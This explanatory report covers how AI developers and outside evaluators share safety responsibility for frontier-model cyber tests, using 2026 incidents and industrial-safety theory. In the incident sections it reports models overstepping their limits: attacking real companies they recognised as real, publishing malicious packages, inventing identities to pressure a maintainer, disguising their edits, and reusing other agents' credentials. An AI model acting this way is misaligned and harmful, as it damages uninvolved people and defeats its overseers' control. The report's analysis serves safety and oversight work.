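# Splitting safety responsibility between AI developers and third-party evaluators

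## How outside testing of frontier models is organised

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what such systems can do. Before releasing one, the company that trained it (the developer) tests it for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Often the developer also gives an outside organisation (the evaluator) early access to run its own tests. Some of these tests are themselves hazardous because they have a capable model attack computers with its usual filters off, sometimes on machines that the developer does not run. In 2026, several such tests reached real companies and people. The developer and evaluator therefore have to agree who keeps the test safe. Oil, chemical and construction companies have long faced the same problem when one firm does dangerous work for another.

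### Why developers use outside evaluators, and who they are

A company that tests its own product has an interest in the result. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues (2026) argue for outside verification of developers' safety claims, so that the public doesn't have to rely on firms "grading their own homework", which has a mixed record in other industries. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, is more reserved in its technical report on third-party assessments. It holds that outsiders bring independent methods and specialist knowledge but cannot replace internal testing, because a developer's own staff know the system better.

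There are also practical reasons for outside testing. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, writes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its partners offer more varied environments and scenarios than it could build alone. Variety matters because the most serious error in this kind of testing is the false negative, where the test misses a dangerous ability that the model has. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, expect outside reviewers with different methods to expose some of a developer's blind spots. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also commits its signatories to give independent evaluators sufficient access, information, time and resources, as Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) note in *Developing a Framework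 for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*.

Outside evaluators include private firms, non-profits and government bodies. Irregular, a private firm formerly called Pattern Labs, specialises in cybersecurity tests. *Introducing Frontier AI Security* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK government among those Irregular has worked with, and reports $80 million in funding. METR, a non-profit, measures how far AI systems can carry out substantial general-purpose tasks. Apollo Research tests for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals the developer did not intend. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. It can draw on national-security expertise that private firms lack. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers.

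None of these evaluators certifies a model as safe. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, UK AISI judged the science of evaluation too new for certification and described its results as a snapshot of a system's abilities and weaknesses.

### One cyber evaluation, from contract to report

Outside testing begins with written agreements between the developer and the evaluator. Charnock and colleagues list the usual ones as a non-disclosure agreement, an engagement letter and rules of engagement. Practice is less standard on what these agreements should settle. After the 2026 incidents, OpenAI (2026) announced a review of how it agrees the scope of a test (the targets, actions and networks permitted for the model), how it handles requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and what it expects on isolation, monitoring and stop conditions.

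Next the evaluator decides what to measure. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the firm that became Irregular, starts with the decision the test will inform, such as whether to release the model. The next steps are to work out who might misuse the model and how, which abilities that person would need from it, and at what level each ability becomes dangerous. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a test designed in a similar way. The imagined attacker is a malicious employee at a medium-sized company who wants sensitive data from a production database, and the model has to survey the company's systems, find and use private keys, extract the data and try to avoid detection.

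Evaluators use capture-the-flag challenges, a format borrowed from human hacking contests, so that a computer can score a model's attempt at such a scenario without an expert's judgement. The player must break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. In Irregular's challenges the flag is usually a random string that nobody could guess, and a run succeeds when that string appears in a command, in a command's output or in the model's answer. Larger challenges use a cyber range, a simulated network that imitates a real organisation's. Evaluators give the targets realistic details, including invented company names, because a model's performance against an obviously artificial target would be weak evidence of how it would perform against a real firm.

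Testers run the model with a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep it away from all other systems, and a harness, which gives the model its task and tools and records what it does. The harness first sends a prompt that states the goal, describes the environment and explains the tools. The model replies with a command, such as a scan of the local network. The harness executes the command inside the sandbox and returns the output, and the model chooses its next command. This loop continues until the model finds the flag or reaches the allowed number of turns. A poorly designed harness can make a capable model look weak, and OpenAI points out that results now depend on this setup and on the task environment as well as on the model.

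The same model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so a single run is weak evidence of what it can do. Irregular typically runs at least thousands of simulations before a release, on the new model and at least one older model for comparison, with a turnaround of about 48 to 72 hours. Individual runs can be long; the seven in which Claude models broke into real systems each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, according to Anthropic's later assessment.

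These schedules are tight. Under the European code, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, yet Charnock and colleagues found that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The code's figure covers the whole period of access, while Irregular's covers a batch of runs, so the two are not directly comparable. Charnock and colleagues worry that hurried evaluations produce shallow results, because evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or re-run failed ones. Hurry plausibly also leaves less time to check that the sandbox is sealed, a problem their paper does not consider.

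Each run leaves a transcript, a full record of what the model wrote, the commands it issued and the responses it received. *Best Practice*, a guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, recommends keeping complete logs, starting with small trial runs and reading transcripts, especially those of failed or odd runs. Scores alone can mislead, because a model may find a solution file left in the environment or look up the answer online and still be scored as successful.

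Finally, the evaluator reports to the developer, which uses the findings to design safeguards and decide on release. The developer often publishes some of the findings in the model's system card, a document that describes its testing. Government evaluators also publish their own results. UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

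### Why safeguards come off and the internet sometimes goes on

A released model has two sorts of protection against misuse. It is trained to refuse harmful requests, and filters called classifiers scan its inputs and outputs and block prohibited material such as malware. In a test with reduced safeguards, the classifiers are off. Some tests go further and use a "helpful-only" version of the model, which was never trained to refuse. The Claude models in the 2026 incidents ran without classifiers but had kept their safety training.

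Reducing safeguards during testing helps evaluators measure a model's underlying ability. If a filtered model fails to break into a server, the evaluator cannot tell whether it lacked the skill or the filter stopped it. Users may later find a way round the filter and gain access to that ability, so a developer that tests only the filtered model may underestimate how dangerous it is. However, reducing safeguards removes one layer of protection during the test. Anthropic believes that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour in the incidents it disclosed in July 2026, and it accepts that testing without them is safe "only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

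Internet access is harder to settle, for reasons Gekker and colleagues set out in 2025. A model with a connection might look up a published weakness when the test was meant to show whether it could discover one, but a test without a connection no longer resembles the real threat, because real attackers are online. Irregular nonetheless holds that controlled access is sometimes critical for realism. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which the institute deliberately gave models internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions like those of a capable human attacker. The institute had judged the risk of doing so acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities grew.

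Practice has since moved towards isolating tests from the internet. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks outside partners who test its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to use a sandbox that has no internet access by default and whose only outside connection is to the model. If a test needs more access, Anthropic and the partner discuss it.

### Two layouts

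That one permitted link is an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. In the most common description of outside access, the model stays on the developer's servers, and the evaluator runs a harness on its own machines that sends prompts through the API and receives replies. The model's commands run in the evaluator's sandbox. The developer never has to hand over the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, which a thief would want. This layout splits knowledge of the test between the two organisations. The evaluator knows how its network is wired, which the developer cannot see. The developer knows exactly which model is answering and which filters are on, and the evaluator has to take its word for much of this.

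Alternatively, the evaluator can work inside the developer's environment, either on its premises or through accounts on its systems. Charnock and colleagues suggest this for tests that need to examine a model's internals closely, with precautions borrowed from auditing in other industries, such as temporary accounts that expire, escorts for visitors and logs of who opened which file. The developer controls the machines and the network, while the evaluator supplies the tasks and its own judgement. This lets a single organisation check the whole setup, but that organisation is the developer, whose product is being tested.

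In practice, the developer and the outside evaluator can each set up part of the same evaluation. In the runs behind the incidents disclosed in July 2026, Anthropic wrote the prompt and told the model it had no internet access, but the environment Irregular built was connected to the internet. The boundary between the two organisations' software also varies from job to job, because Irregular's platform can attach either to a bare model or to a model already running in someone else's harness.

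### Levels of access

Developers and evaluators have lacked shared terms for how much of a model an outsider may see. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, each combining access to the model, information about it and time.

| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Send prompts and read outputs, including the model's written reasoning; use helpful-only versions; switch filters on or off | Minimal | At least 20 business days | Minor updates, low-risk models |
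| AL2, "grey-box" | Also train the model further on chosen data, see the probabilities behind each word and read the filters' responses | Substantial | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3, "white-box" | Also inspect and alter the model's internal calculations and test the filters directly | Comprehensive | More than 20 business days | Step-changes in capability, or cases where release depends on the result |

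The access levels describe what would be appropriate under the paper's reading of the European code, and actual access often falls short of them. When the paper was written, in January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed commercial model.

Helpful-only models and disabled filters are in the first row, the lowest level, because they reveal little about how the model works. The scale tracks how much an evaluator could learn or leak, and a test at the lowest level can still endanger people who have no part in it. Charnock and colleagues mostly discuss the risks of stolen secrets, leaked methods and misuse by a dishonest evaluator. Hurel and colleagues, writing two months before the July disclosures, list seven categories of risk from outside access, including model theft, credential compromise and accidental exposure. They count network access among the things an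 evaluator may need, but none of their categories covers an honest evaluator whose test attacks a third party.

### Answering for the findings and answering for the harm

In outside testing, the evaluator is responsible for ensuring that the test measured what it was meant to measure and that nobody softened the report. Someone must also be responsible for any damage the test does while it runs. The evaluator needs to be independent of the developer to produce good findings, since a developer that designs the test can bias it. But the two organisations also need to work closely to prevent damage, because each has information the other needs.

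Before the 2026 incidents, nobody had clearly settled who was responsible for damage. Afterwards, Anthropic said it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", Irregular promised a clearer process for agreeing each test's setup with its customers, and UK AISI announced tighter controls on its own ranges. These commitments are sensible, but each organisation chose its own.

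### Clients, contractors and safety management systems

Hazardous industries have for decades divided safety responsibility between a client, the company that owns a site or orders a job, and a contractor, the firm that does the work with its own people and equipment. For an offshore well, an oil company typically hires a drilling contractor that owns the rig, as well as specialists for tasks such as cementing. Each firm has its own safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling hazards. These procedures cover who may authorise dangerous work, what training workers need, how staff report faults, and how managers check that people follow the rules.

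A worker can die even when the client and the contractor both have sound safety systems. For example, a contractor's fitter might open a pipe that he believes the client's operators have drained, while the operators believe he is starting tomorrow. Safety engineers use the term "interface" for any point where one organisation's safety depends on what another does, knows or assumes. An interface control is a rule, document or technical check that keeps a hazard from being missed there.

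In AI testing, the developer is roughly the client and the evaluator roughly the contractor. However, a government institute is not a hired firm, and a developer cannot simply give it orders. The location of the work can also be reversed. A refinery's contractors work on the client's plant, where the client can watch them, whereas evaluators who test a model through an API do the dangerous work at their own site, and the developer supplies the hazard from a distance.

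## What went wrong in the evaluation incidents of 2026

In the first seven months of 2026, AI models broke into real companies' systems during tests that Irregular had built for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. In late July, models from Anthropic and OpenAI also went after real people and software projects during a test at UK AISI. No model had to break out of a sealed environment to do this. Both evaluators' environments had an open connection to the internet, by mistake at Irregular and by choice at UK AISI. (OpenAI's better-known Hugging Face incident, in which its models did break out, happened in an internal test with no outside evaluator.)

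### How Claude models reached real companies

Anthropic's prompts for Irregular's capture-the-flag challenges wrongly told Claude that it was offline and set no limit on where it could look for the flag. When a model got stuck inside the simulated network, or saw a promising route outside it, nothing stopped it from leaving. The break-ins used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and Anthropic found no sign of complex ones.

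In the earliest known case, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, could not, and then broke into third-party systems. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm from AI, lists the case as unauthorised administrator access. Anthropic has studied it less closely than the later cases and, based on a preliminary review, does not consider it more severe.

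Claude Opus 4.7 did the most serious damage, in four runs of a single challenge. Irregular had invented a company for the model to attack, but its name matched a real company's website domain. When the model had trouble reaching the simulated target, it found the real company online and attacked that instead. It took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later added that the model had also deleted records. The model's written reasoning shows that it recognised the company as real in all four runs, but it continued the attack each time.

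Claude Mythos 5 harmed a real company while trying to attack a simulated one. It published malicious code on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed, so that the simulated company would install it. The model put great effort into opening an account there, and even tried to obtain money. The code stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, all of which Anthropic believes belonged to security firms that check new software for malware. One firm's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into the firm's live database.

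In the remaining case, an unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It then worked out that the company was not part of the exercise and stopped.

Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents across six runs. The search relied on an AI agent and missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access. Staff found these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, which is to investigate the incidents independently. They included the January case, which brought the total to four incidents across seven runs.

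Anthropic then expanded its search to about 481 million transcripts, most of them from outside cyber testing. It first filtered for signs of a connection, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts this flagged. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar severity. Finding all four is some evidence that the method works, although Anthropic already knew what they looked like.

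### The other three developers

OpenAI's case closely resembles the Opus 4.7 one. Its models were also told they had no internet access, but Irregular had left the environment connected, and the fictional target again shared its name with a real domain. According to OpenAI, one model exploited a basic weakness in the real website, then found credentials and used them to operate the site. Irregular has identified no effect beyond that site's data.

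A Meta model assigned to hack a fictitious company instead broke into a real one whose website used the same name, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) identifies the model as a pre-release version of Muse Spark 1.1 and reports that the break-in happened in early July and that the model changed the website's database. Meta's security team reviewed more than 10,000 records of the model's activity. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026).

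Google's three cases also involved Irregular as the outside evaluator. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that Irregular confirmed this and traced the cases to the same security issues as the others. In May, Gemini had to retrieve information from a fictional company that again shared its name with a real one. It guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in two. Google maintains that the model stopped each time it identified the company as real. *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Google called the episode "mistaken identity" and, because it saw no misalignment, did not disclose it until the Wall Street Journal asked.

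It's hard to say how many companies were affected in total. Irregular acknowledges that models from several customers attacked the domain with the matching name, so adding the developers' separate counts would probably count that company more than once. It also means that different developers' models could attack the same company without any developer seeing a pattern, since only Irregular worked with all four.

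### Who knew, and when

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into third-party systems; Anthropic finds out in August |
| April | The first of the three incidents that Anthropic will disclose in July |
| May | Gemini gets into three companies' systems |
| Early July | Muse Spark 1.1 breaks into a company and changes its website's database |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face incident |
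| 23 July | Anthropic begins reviewing old transcripts and stops all its cyber evaluations |
| 24 July | Anthropic identifies three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic tells Irregular and contacts the affected organisations, reaching two of the three |
| 29 July | Irregular tells OpenAI about the incident with its models |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its first report |
| 4–5 August | OpenAI and then Meta disclose their cases |
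| September | Anthropic publishes the January case and revises its explanation of the others |
| 18 September | Google confirms its three cases |

Anthropic found the July cases within a day of starting to look, but nobody had looked before then. It began its review only because OpenAI had disclosed an unrelated accident. Neither Irregular nor the first two victims Anthropic reached had noticed anything. PyPI's security systems removed the malicious code but did not identify it as the product of an AI evaluation.

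The companies notified one another quickly after detection. Anthropic told Irregular three days after identifying the incidents, with a weekend in between, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later. Irregular gives only "late July" as the date of its notices to the other developers. Public disclosure took longer. Constantin (2026) points out in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the four developers disclosed separately over seven weeks, which made a problem at one supplier look like a string of unrelated breakouts.

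### Misconfiguration or misunderstanding

In its July report, Anthropic gave two different explanations for the open connection. It blamed a "misunderstanding" with its partner, and it also wrote that neither company had known about the misconfiguration. In a misunderstanding, the evaluator knows the environment is online and assumes the developer knows too, whereas in an unnoticed misconfiguration, both wrongly believe it is offline. A written agreement about the setup would resolve a misunderstanding, but it would not fix a misconfiguration unless someone also tested the network.

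Irregular has mostly described the problem as a misconfiguration. In August it wrote that internet access was "unintentionally made available", and its chief executive, Dan Lahav, gave a similar account at a Bloomberg event in London on 3 November. According to EconoTimes, citing Bloomberg's report, Lahav said that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests and that Irregular corrected the problem the same day. He also cited time pressure, which is believable given Irregular's usual turnaround of two to three days.

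An unnamed source, however, told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so it was unclear how each side expected the "typically internet-enabled evaluations" to run. By this account, internet access was normal for these tests, and Irregular may never have understood that its customers wanted it turned off.

The statements made on the record deserve more weight than one anonymous remark. Still, Irregular wrote that its promised new process for agreeing setups was meant "to prevent future misunderstandings", which suggests that there had been a misunderstanding. One guess that fits all of these statements is that tests of this kind often ran online, the developers expected isolation, and nobody applied the setting that would have provided it. Whichever account is right, a short test of the connection before each run would have exposed the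 fault. If Irregular fixed it in a day, and if the January case had the same cause as the July ones, then a fault that took one day to fix went undetected for about six months.

### One issue or several incidents

Irregular says that all the public disclosures concern one underlying issue, which came from "a single evaluation scenario", and that they are "not materially separate incidents". Anthropic's report contradicts part of this. Each of its three July incidents reportedly involved a different fictional scenario, and only one depended on the matching company name. The malicious package on PyPI and the research model's attack did not. The open connection may well be a single fault, but it led to separate attacks on different victims.

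Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, made the same objection in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, saying that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". Rob Robinson, who runs the publisher ComplexDiscovery, went further in an analysis for EDRM (2026), finding distinct failures of containment, configuration, authorisation and benchmark integrity. But Robinson was counting all of the summer's disclosures, including OpenAI's Hugging Face incident and one at the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The Irregular cases alone have much more in common, and Constantin has a point in treating them as a matter of managing a supplier.

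Irregular gave three explanations for the matching name. It said that it normally checks invented names against real companies and attributed this miss to "human oversight", that the real domain was not widely known, and, as a general lesson, that someone may register a matching domain after a test has been designed. Woodward objected that these describe, respectively, a failure to follow the process, an unavoidable limit of the process, and bad timing, and that only one can have caused the match. Irregular proposes to recheck names before every run, which would catch a newly registered domain. But if the domain already existed and the first check missed it, the same check might well miss it again.

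Other outsiders were harsher. Zack Korman, who runs an AI security company, called the August post "full of excuses". Irregular had argued that these tests are difficult to monitor because fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations went wrong, usually after hundreds of turns, and because a model that is supposed to be hacking looks suspicious all the time. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec replied that Irregular should have solved this problem before selling its services. Irregular's argument holds for judging whether a particular command is legitimate, but it's much weaker for spotting traffic that leaves the network, because any contact with a public address is a warning sign in an environment that is supposed to be offline.

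Irregular also did not give a total number of incidents. The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* reports that in early August the company declined to tell a reporter whether other clients had the same problem. Later that month, Irregular wrote that it had timed its post to follow public comments from all relevant customers. Google had not commented by then and did not do so for weeks, although Irregular says it told all the relevant developers in late July. Irregular may not have been free to name Google if it owed its client confidentiality. Even so, anyone reading the August post would have wrongly concluded that the list of developers was complete.

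Irregular does not appear to have lost business over this. Its technology chief, Omer Nevo, told Globes (*Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm*, 2026) that the company had lost no clients and its relations with them had grown stronger.

### Whether the prompts set a scope

Anthropic states that none of its four prompts specified which systems were in scope. Irregular writes that in the challenge where the target shared a name with a real company, the model's instructions included the target's name and internal addresses. Both statements can be true, because giving a model the target's addresses does not forbid it from going elsewhere. Opus 4.7 reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise because it had the right name and was reachable from the exercise network.

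In July, Anthropic thought that Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly marked what was in and out of scope. Its later experiments suggest this was optimistic. Researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run from points shortly before harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier, and in none without a reminder.

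These replays started when the model was already well into its attack, and stating the scope at the beginning might have prevented the attack. But Irregular reports that its models usually strayed after hundreds of turns, and an instruction that loses half its effect within three turns is unreliable over that many.

### Setup failure or model failure

Anthropic changed its mind about how much its own models were to blame. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the setup had misled models that were otherwise doing as asked. Its evidence included the models' repeated written statements that they were in a simulation. By September Anthropic had concluded that it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed. It now describes two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model explains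 away evidence that its surroundings are real, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing its task even when this could do harm.

The best evidence for biased reasoning comes from a test in which researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs it had received during the incident, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system, while the model had clearly labelled about 1% that way during the incident. So the model could recognise the evidence, but something about being in the middle of the task led it to read the evidence differently.

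The case that Mythos 5 was reckless rests on replays in which researchers strengthened the evidence that its target was real. When they added signs of a real network as the model was about to commit to its plan, the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. It gave up the original plan only when researchers added a line explicitly saying that the host was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to carry out the plan in 22% of replays.

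Irregular and Google both consider the models' behaviour less significant. Irregular does not think the case of the matching name reveals anything notable about any particular model, because the real website had such poor security. This is a fair point about the models' ability, but it has little bearing on whether a model should have attacked the site. Google's head of security engineering, Heather Adkins, said that Gemini "acted appropriately" because it stopped. Stopping is better than continuing, but Anthropic's unreleased research model also stopped, and it carried on in most cases when researchers replayed its run. A model that stops in three runs may therefore not stop reliably.

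Anthropic's revised view is more persuasive, partly because it reflects badly on the company's own product. The setup was also at fault, and Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The developer was responsible for a model that ignored warning signs, and the evaluator for a network that let the model act on its mistake. If either the model or the network had worked properly, the incidents might not have happened.

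### The UK AISI case

UK AISI deliberately gave models internet access while comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. Between 25 and 28 July, it ran seven models on the two ranges 122 times in total, with the developers' misuse filters off. In 10 of those runs, models took actions on the live internet that the institute had not approved.

UK AISI counted 19 such actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in the same run. Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. Anthropic's first search found six bad runs in 141,006, or roughly one in 23,500. The two rates measure different things, because UK AISI counted acts such as misusing an outside account, while Anthropic counted break-ins. Even so, a gap that wide suggests that combining a hard task with open internet access leads to this behaviour far more often than the Irregular figures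 imply.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run what it had sent. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected a file opened it in a secure environment. The institute has found no resulting harm, but it concedes that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on the vigilance of individuals.

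Separate runs also affected one another. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with accounts for them to reuse. Later agents found and used what it had left. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol picked up and used a GitHub access token that another company's agent had left in the open. A third organisation was running that test.

Unlike Anthropic's prompt, this one set a scope. It identified the networks that the models could attack and named several systems as off limits, but it did not say what they could do with the internet connection. The institute explains that such instructions had not seemed necessary for models with safety training. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt also led the agent to think that no solution existed within the rules. That would push any determined problem-solver to look outside the rules, but it cannot be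 the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

Monitoring was also weak, as nobody was watching the evaluation while it ran. On 28 July, three days after the first unsanctioned actions, UK AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and had terminated every run within an hour, but the institute did not tell OpenAI until 3 August, six days after the alarm.

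UK AISI's disclosure was better than Irregular's. The institute named the models, counted the actions, gave the time of detection and announced plans for an independent review by METR. It could speak more freely because it owned the range, had itself decided to open the connection, and had no paying client to protect.

### Sorting the failures

The table below sorts the organisations' mistakes into five types. A wrong shared assumption is a false belief about the setup that people in more than one organisation relied on. An unowned check is one that would have caught the fault, but that nobody was responsible for doing at the right moment. Missing scope means no instruction marked the relevant actions or systems as off limits. A missing monitor means nobody was watching closely enough to intervene during the run. Late notice means people who needed to know about an incident heard about it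 late.

Some placements in the table are judgement calls. For example, if Irregular knew that its environment was online, the first row describes two conflicting assumptions rather than one shared mistake. The table leaves out the models' own misconduct, and the January model's failed attempt to abort its task, which fits none of the five types.

| Case | What failed | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular | Developers told their models that they had no internet access, and the environment had it | Wrong shared assumption |
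| Irregular | Nobody tested every route to the internet before the runs began | Unowned check |
| Irregular | Irregular's name check missed a real domain, and nobody repeated the check before each run | Unowned check |
| Irregular | Anthropic's prompts did not put any system off limits | Missing scope |
| Irregular | Nobody watched the runs closely enough to see models leave the network; the January case went unnoticed until August | Missing monitor |
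| Irregular | Google's cases became public about seven weeks after Irregular told the developers | Late notice |
| UK AISI | The institute kept to a judgement about internet access that it had made for weaker models | Unowned check |
| UK AISI | Some prompts wrongly led the agent to think that the task had no solution within the rules | Unowned check |
| UK AISI | The prompt named the networks to attack but set no rules for using the internet or approaching people | Missing scope |
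| UK AISI | General security monitoring caught the activity only after three days | Missing monitor |
| UK AISI | OpenAI heard about its model's actions six days after the alarm | Late notice |

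## Why hazards are missed between organisations

Four of the eleven failures listed above were checks that nobody was responsible for making. Researchers who studied industrial accidents described this kind of gap long before anyone tested AI models. Their explanation starts with a single factory, but it applies more strongly to two separate companies.

### Boundary areas and overlap areas

Jacques Leplat, a French psychologist who studied industrial work, argued that accidents are most likely where two controllers' areas of control meet. A controller is any person, team or program that steers a process. In these boundary areas, each controller runs its own part of the process, and neither is clearly responsible for what lies between the parts. In Leplat's example, a signal at a steelworks showed transport workers the state of the blast furnace. When the signal broke, the furnace and transport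 departments each waited for the other to fix it.

In an overlap area, two controllers act on the same thing and can give it conflicting instructions. For example, a plant operator may open a valve to send cooling water to a hot reactor while a contractor's supervisor orders it shut because fitters have the pipe open further along. Each order makes sense given what that person knows, but following either endangers somebody. Leplat found that 67% of the technical incidents that damaged equipment in the steel industry happened where groups worked jointly, although such areas made up only a small part of the activity.

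The Irregular tests had a boundary failure, because nobody checked the connection, and an overlap failure, because the developer's prompt contradicted the evaluator's network.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, adopted Leplat's distinction in an accident model called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). STAMP treats accidents as the result of inadequate control, rather than of a broken part as older models do, because a system can cause an accident while every part works as designed. At one chemical plant, programmers had set a computer to sound an alarm and leave all its settings unchanged if a fault appeared. A low-oil warning arrived just after catalyst had entered the reactor, when the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water. The computer kept the flow low, as programmed, and the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air.

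In STAMP, a controller needs a goal, a way to act on the process, a way to observe it, and a process model, which is its working picture of the current state. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare explain that accidents often occur when this picture is wrong. Two organisations have two pictures to keep accurate. In 2024, a contractor's crew at the PEMEX refinery in Deer Park, Texas, opened a joint in a pipe that still held pressurised hydrogen sulphide, instead of one on a nearby section. Two contract workers died and 13 other people suffered injuries, according to Chemical Processing's *Who's Responsible When a Contractor Gets Killed?*

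Feedback keeps a process model accurate only if it measures the right thing. In several major accidents, including the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the control panel indicated that a valve had moved when the wiring registered only that power had reached it. A developer that accepts an evaluator's word that a sandbox is offline has a similar problem, because it has learned only what the evaluator believes about the network.

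Faverge, another researcher of industrial work, suggested that problems at the boundary between two groups grow with the number of management levels between the workers and their nearest common manager. The two steelworks departments presumably shared a director, but a developer and an outside evaluator have no common manager.

### Why a second checker can add little

A natural response is to have both organisations check the setup. Engineers call this redundancy. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) gives the example of a part with a 0.0001 chance of failing over some period. If two such parts fail independently, meaning that one failure does not make the other more likely, their probabilities multiply, and the chance of both failing is only 0.00000001.

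A second check helps less when it misses faults for the same reasons as the first. Suppose a developer and an evaluator each inspect a test environment, and each misses 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, only 1% of faults (10% of 10%) get past both. Now suppose half of each one's misses share a cause, such as an error in a network diagram they both use. Both then miss the same 5% of faults. Their other misses are independent and coincide for about 0.25% of faults (5% of 5%), so about 5.25% get past both, more than five times as many as with independent checks. If each organisation skips its inspection because it relies on the other's, every fault gets through.

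| Arrangement | Faults missed out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| One check | 100 |
| Two independent checks | 10 |
| Two checks, with half of each one's misses sharing a cause | 52 or 53 |
| Two organisations, each relying on the other to check | 1,000 |

Something close to the last row happened before the launch of a Milstar, an American military satellite. Nobody tested the rocket's software with the actual data tape it would use, because everyone assumed someone else was doing it. The tape contained errors that kept the rocket from steering properly, and the satellite was lost.

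Downer describes several cases where apparently separate safeguards failed together. The Ariane 5 rocket's backup guidance computer was identical to its main one, so the same number shut down both. On a Lockheed airliner, the same staff serviced all three engines and left the oil seals out of all three. Engineers respond by making the safeguards different. Airlines that fly twin-engined aircraft across wide oceans must have different people do the same maintenance job on each engine, and some aircraft measure altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite. According to Downer, experiments suggest that varied designs are safer than identical ones, though less safe than truly independent ones would be. So a developer probably adds more protection by trying to reach the internet from inside the sandbox than by rereading the evaluator's configuration file.

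People may also try less hard when they know that someone else is checking. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US government to post more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that this could backfire. One of his reasons was "social shirking", where each person does less because they expect the others to make up for it. Another was overcompensation, where people with more protection take more risks.

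How much this matters depends on how strongly people shirk, and Bunn (2004) points out in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that there were no public data on this. In Sagan's illustration, a single guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six achieves nothing. Bunn finds this implausible, since many sites employ large forces. If each new guard instead cuts the others' effectiveness by 5% of its current value, the force's total effectiveness rises to nearly 100% and stays there well beyond 15 guards. Bunn adds that a larger force can have other advantages, such as enough people for a rule that nobody performs a critical task alone.

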